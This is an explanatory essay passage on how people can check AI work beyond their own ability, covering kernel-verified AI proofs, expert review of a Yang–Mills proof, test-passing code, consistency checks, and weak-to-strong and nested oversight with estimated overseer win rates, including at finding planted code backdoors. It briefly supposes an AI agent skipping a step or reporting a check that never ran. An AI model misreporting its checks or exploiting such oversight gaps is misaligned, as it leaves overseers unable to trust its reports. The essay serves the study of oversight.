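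Verification has also found mistakes that running a second kernel might miss. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes an earlier project that uncovered one soundness bug while verifying a Lean kernel. The project had not yet reached the part of lean4lean with the Collatz bug, but de Moura says that finishing the proof for that part would have revealed it.

Despite the extra certainty it provides, con-leche executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel on Mathlib and finishes in about 100 seconds with eight threads. Proof size is a greater problem than speed. One formal proof already exceeds 50 million lines, and some people have proposed libraries of more than a billion. De Moura expects that external kernels will need a more compact export format and a way to check only what has changed.

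### Claude on both sides of the check

Claude helped find the Riemann proof and also helped check it. Claude wrote con-leche, and Sutherland and Rubinstein both used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run their checks. If Claude made the same mistake in two of these roles, the check could miss it.

The Riemann proof and con-leche could in principle share a misunderstanding of Lean's logic. But Lean's official kernel had checked con-leche's consistency proof, and nanoda, written by Bailey, separately accepted the Riemann proof. The result would therefore still have strong support without con-leche.

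An agent that runs a check could also skip a step or report a pass that never happened. Other people don't have to trust its report, because Sutherland published the logs, the exported proof, the commands, and digital fingerprints that reveal any change to the files. Repeating the con-leche check takes less than four minutes on a machine with 64 threads and about 50 gigabytes of free memory. Dozens of people compiled the proof themselves, and Rubinstein repeated the main checks on different computers.

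Claude did not write the statement of the Riemann hypothesis, so there was less risk of a shared misunderstanding. The definition was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Axiom's classification of finite simple groups is less protected because its statement depends on definitions in Tau Ceti, a library of AI-generated Lean code. If an AI system misunderstood a definition in the same way when writing the statement and the proof, every kernel could accept the result. Keeping AI out of the kernels would not prevent this, so people's time is better spent reading definitions than re-running checks that have already passed.

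### Correctness without understanding

Two days after the Riemann proof appeared, nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end. According to Torres, Terence Tao placed it at the far end of a range from proofs that people can read to proofs that exist only in Lean. Scott Aaronson expected the proof to stand but thought extracting its ideas would take years.

For many purposes, mathematicians need only know that the theorem is true. For example, results that assumed the Riemann hypothesis no longer depend on an unproved claim. Volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with existing formal mathematics to obtain Robin's inequality, a statement about the divisors of whole numbers. Maier reports that the result passed a full Comparator run, though nobody involved needed to understand the original argument.

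Extending the method is harder without understanding it. The proof covers the Riemann hypothesis and its analogue for Dirichlet L-functions, but mathematicians expect similar statements to hold for broader families. To adapt the argument, they would need to know which steps depend on special features of the Dirichlet case, and a kernel's check does not show this.

People may be able to follow a proof's reasoning but have no quick way to establish whether all of it is right. This was true of Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI, which Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted on the day of Alpöge's release. Torres reports that about eight hours later, several people had contacted Vakil about problems they had found with the help of AI models.

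Work on understanding Alpöge's proof began at once. Jay (2026) reports in the Chinese news article *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that the final argument uses only 6.6% of the original code, while the rest builds the tools that argument needs. Deleting unused code would have shortened the proof by at most about 8%, so Sernau's team had to restructure the argument to reach 76,000 lines. The team also released a longer edition of about 300,000 lines with explanations for human readers.

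*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components and locates the main difficulty in one estimate about prime numbers. With help from Claude and other models, Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide that derives the Riemann hypothesis from a similar inequality. The guide reduces that inequality to 13 further hypotheses but doesn't fully prove any of them. Readers can follow much of the route to the theorem but still have to rely on the Lean code for the hardest part.

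## Superhuman work without a formal proof

Lean's kernels could check the Riemann proof because mathematicians had already written the hypothesis in a form that a program can read. Nobody has written such a statement for a new drug, a flood-defense plan or a large change to a company's software. When an AI system produces work of this kind that no person could have produced, people can run tests, look for contradictions, wait for results, have weaker AI systems judge it or ask experts to review it.

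Each of these methods has caught real errors. But somebody has to decide what to examine, so they are better at finding mistakes in the work than at revealing what it leaves out or whether it answers the intended question.

### Five experts and a theorem that was too weak

Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists have used its quantum version for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In October 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof, with a formal version in Lean. A proof-checking kernel could verify whether the formal theorem followed from the axioms, but not whether the theory defined in the formal version was Yang–Mills theory.

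Five experts, chaired by David Gross, a Nobel laureate in physics, took on that question. Another member, Arthur Jaffe, had co-written the official description of the prize problem. In a series of public statements, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported on November 3 that they were comparing the definitions and the problem statement with the standard ones.

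Douglas and colleagues had accepted the proof by November 25, but only after writing stronger tests of their own, which the submission passed. They had found OpenAI's formal theorem "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction.

According to *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, the definitions in another attempt to state the problem formally did not tie the formal objects to Yang–Mills theory or to relativity, so a two-dimensional toy model could satisfy them.

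Reviewing one theorem took five senior people about a month, and other mathematicians had to wait. *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* (Lausson, 2026) describes weeks of frustration before the proof went online on November 10, with a part still missing. The group defended a short hold before release but said that reviewers should not set such a policy for themselves. It then released everything else it had from OpenAI, marked as unassessed and with the known problems listed. According to KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, the group's wider task extends to the full theory of the strong force and to completions of the Standard Model of particle physics. Other researchers have also sent in their own work, and the group cannot promise to review it all.

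### Proving the same result again

Experts can also try to reach the result by a different method. On October 2, 2026, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is at most 9/4. The proof showed that fast enough algorithms exist but did not construct one. By October 30, *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) had given an explicit algorithm that reaches the same bound.

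Pass started from one of OpenAI's lemmas, but generalized it and proved the new version himself. Suppose someone wants to multiply one polynomial A, in the variable z, by each of c + 1 others, P₁ to P_(c+1). The method multiplies A by the c differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on, shifts the results by increasing powers of z, and adds them up. Nearly everything cancels, leaving

A·P₁ − z^c·A·P_(c+1)

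If c is large enough, these two terms don't overlap, so A·P₁ can be copied straight from the sum, and the other products follow from the differences one at a time. There is also a gap between the two terms, and Pass fits part of one further product into it. The method therefore gets c + 2 outputs from c multiplications. Repeating it in many variables gives a way to multiply matrices with any exponent above

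(3/2) · log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

For c = 10, this is about 2.367, already below the 2.3712 that earlier methods reached. For c = 100, it is 2.261. As c grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, so the expression approaches 9/4.

Pass's proof does not use OpenAI's existence argument, so a mistake in that argument could not have carried over. He starts from the same idea, but in a form that a reader can test with pencil and paper. Maier reports that Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam also obtained the bound, over every field (a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide).

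Re-derivation worked quickly here because the idea was short once somebody had found it, but it would not work quickly for a quarter of a million pages.

### Reviewing 722 papers

Most AI mathematics gets much less attention. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results it released on October 6 into 372 groups. Chen's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimate that each result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. An expert who spent only a week on each group would need more than seven years to review them all.

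OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which broke the argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. A reviewer who took the construction as given could have checked every step of either dependent paper and found no error.

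None of the three papers had Lean code. Three out of 722 is 0.4%, but that isn't an error rate, because nobody had reviewed most of the others. The Xena Project wrote in November that even for the papers with Lean code, people had not yet systematically checked what the code proved.

Expert readers also notice problems that a correctness check doesn't look for. For example, a correct proof can fail to mention that someone else did much of the work. Miller (2026), in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, criticized the citations in ten results that OpenAI announced in August.

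Readers can also find unannounced results. OpenAI's November paper on matrix multiplication contains a new lower bound for another problem, deciding whether all the items in a list are different. Earlier bounds of this kind grew only in proportion to the length of the list, while this one grows faster. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, OpenAI had not noticed the bound's importance, and two outside mathematicians pointed it out.

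### Passing tests and being fit to merge

Running tests on software is a substitute for expert review that takes less work. In August 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the two in *Research Update: Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. In 38% of the attempts, its code passed the tests that the projects' developers had written for the task.

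METR's reviewers then read code that had passed the tests and judged that none of it was ready to add to the project as it stood. The code often did its main job, but it lacked tests of its own, documentation or the project's usual formatting. The reviewers estimated that a developer who knew the project would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing attempt, about a third of the time the whole task had taken a person. The tests had therefore saved some work, but counting passes as finished work would have badly overestimated the model.

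The sample was small and the model is now old. Newer benchmarks try to measure the stricter standard directly. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition released in October 2026, grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. In a comparison that Anthropic published in November, even the highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5.2, reached only 49.1%. The tasks differ from METR's, so comparing this score with METR's figure of zero wouldn't measure progress.

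Because maintainers know the project and can read a change, they can judge whether the code is readable, whether it does more than anyone asked for and whether it will cause problems in two years. If an AI system rewrites a million lines at once, a maintainer can't judge the whole change this way, and the tests may be the only check left.

### Contradictions without an answer key

People can sometimes show that a system's answers are wrong without knowing the right ones. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) ask a model for several related answers and check whether they violate a rule that any correct set of answers must obey. They tried this on three tasks.

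Some chess positions look different but are equivalent. Swapping the colors of all the pieces and flipping the board gives Black exactly the prospects that White had before. The valuations of the two positions must therefore correspond, and one can check this without knowing who is winning. Fluri and colleagues found equivalent positions that a chess engine valued in opposite ways.

The world record time in the 100 meters can only fall, so if a model forecasts 9.50 seconds for 2030 and 9.55 for 2040, at least one forecast is wrong. GPT-4 made errors of this type. In a legal task, an AI judge granted a defendant bail only after researchers added a felony to his criminal record.

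The rules differ in strength. The chess rule follows from the rules of the game, and the rule about records follows from the definition of a record. The bail rule is a judgment that a worse criminal history should never help a defendant. Most people would accept that judgment, but someone still has to defend it.

A contradiction can also show the minimum size of an error. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a bill will pass and, asked separately, a 60% chance that it won't. If the best available estimate for passing is p, the first forecast is off by |0.6 − p| and the second by |0.6 − (1 − p)| = |p − 0.4|. These two errors add up to at least 0.2 whatever p is, so at least one forecast is off by 10 percentage points or more, though the check doesn't reveal which.

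A model that answers 50% to both questions would pass, even though its forecasts are useless. The consistency floor for pairs of models has the same weakness, since it reveals only errors that contradict each other.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended the forecasting checks by measuring each contradiction as the guaranteed profit a trader could make from it. In the bill example, the trader would sell the model two bets for 60 cents each, one paying $1 if the bill passes and the other paying $1 if it fails. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whether or not the bill passes. On questions whose outcomes were already known, more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. Consistency is therefore a useful early signal of accuracy on events years away, though training a model to be consistent might not make it more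 accurate.

### Waiting for the result

Measurements can check a prediction even if nobody understands how it was made. Since 1994, a contest called CASP has given teams the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many of the shapes to within about the width of an atom. The judges could compare its predictions with the measurements without following the calculation, and entrants could not have copied the answers because they were unpublished. But the test was quick only because other scientists had already spent months or years measuring those proteins.

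Outcomes can also reveal an error only after it has done harm. US regulators approved the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) in 1999 based on clinical trials. Millions of people had taken it by 2004, when its maker withdrew it because a longer trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

Rare harms are especially hard to find in trials. Suppose a drug designed by AI kills one patient in 10,000. A trial that gives it to 3,000 people has only a 26% chance of including at least one such death, because 1 − 0.9999^3000 is about 0.26. A 95% chance would require about 30,000 people, and investigators might still attribute a single death to chance.

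Experiments suit work that people can try on a small scale and undo. If an AI recommends a bad warehouse layout, people lose a week. When people make a decision only once and can't reverse it, the outcome is still strong evidence of whether the recommendation was good, but it comes too late to change the decision.

### Weaker checkers of stronger systems

If people can't keep up, weaker AI systems that they trust might supervise the stronger ones. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tried an early version of this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). *Confirmation bias* (2025), a later paper on the supervision of AI, describes their question as whether a strong model trained on a weak supervisor's labels can outperform that supervisor.

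Burns and colleagues measured success by the share of the gap that the strong model recovered:

(strong model trained on weak labels − weak supervisor) / (strong model trained on right answers − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 90% when trained on correct answers, the gap is 30 percentage points. A strong model that reaches 75% when trained on the supervisor's labels has recovered half of it. When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, the best method recovered close to 80% of the gap. That method encouraged GPT-4 to keep its own answer when it was confident and the label disagreed. Recovery was much lower for predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

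The result was encouraging because the weak labels brought out abilities that GPT-4 already had. But Burns and colleagues knew the right answers, so they could measure how much of the gap remained. A team supervising work beyond its own abilities couldn't calculate the gap or the share of it recovered.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies how the chance of successful supervision changes as the gap in ability grows. It treats supervision as a game between an overseer and a stronger opponent, and rates them with Elo scores, the system used in chess, where a player rated 400 points above another should win about 91% of their games. Each model has one score for general ability and another for each supervision game. The game score rises linearly with general ability, except that it is flat where the model is too weak to play at all and where more ability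 no longer helps.

At a gap of 400 points in general ability, their estimates of the overseer's success were:

| Game | Overseer succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of finding hidden enemies | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor planted in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

A player who is 400 points weaker and has no special advantage would win about 9% of the time, so the overseer had almost no advantage in the last two games. Win rates fell further against stronger opponents.

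These estimates are for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Smaller steps are easier, but more of them are needed. Suppose, with invented figures, that the game gives the overseer an advantage worth 400 points and the final model is 800 points stronger than the first. With n equal steps, the overseer wins each step with probability 1/(1 + 10^((800/n − 400)/400)) and must win every step.

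| Steps | Gap at each step | Success at each step | All steps succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |

Four steps are best here, and the chain still fails two times out of three.

It would not be right to read such numbers as forecasts, since they depend on a lot of simplification.

 

The curves come from games with a clear winner, played by models of known ability, and Engels and colleagues extend them to models stronger than any they tested. A single score for general ability also doesn't show particular strengths, so an overseer that is weak overall may still be very good at finding backdoors.

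The later debate experiments also had mixed results. A stronger model's criticism helped some weaker judges a lot and others hardly at all. People are inconsistent supervisors too. In one experiment in *Confirmation bias*, participants who researched an AI system's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

### Whether checking the parts is enough

The hopeful view is that people can check a piece of work without any one of them understanding all of it. Thousands of engineers can each vouch for some part of an airliner, though none can vouch for every part. Similarly, a specialist can find a sign error in one lemma without being able to follow the rest of the proof.

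The arithmetic supports this up to a point. Suppose an AI system's plan has 200 parts, each with an independent 1% chance of containing an error. The plan has only a 13% chance of being free of such errors. If separate checks find and correct 90% of the errors, that chance rises to 82%.

But the calculation includes only errors within individual parts. Suppose a city's planned flood walls would send water into a town downstream that the plan doesn't mention. Hydrologists could correctly confirm the water levels in the city, engineers that the walls will hold, and accountants the cost, without anyone finding the problem. Having more hydrologists check the city's water levels wouldn't reveal it either.

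The real cases have gaps of this kind. The problem with the Yang–Mills proof was the match between the theorem and its name, which isn't part of any step in the proof. The code METR reviewed passed its tests but lacked things the tests didn't cover.

Supporters of checking by parts can reply that the list of parts can be checked too. The Yang–Mills group did something close to this when it wrote its own tests instead of relying on the one OpenAI offered. Reviewers could generally list what a good answer must cover before they see the proposer's version, so that its framing doesn't influence them. For the flood plan, adding someone from the downstream town would improve that list more than adding a second team from the city.

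This answer works best where people already know what complete work looks like. The physicists had an official description of their problem that was more than 20 years old. For a kind of work nobody has attempted before, reviewers would have to write the list without that experience, and people may discover some of the missing items only when the work is in use.
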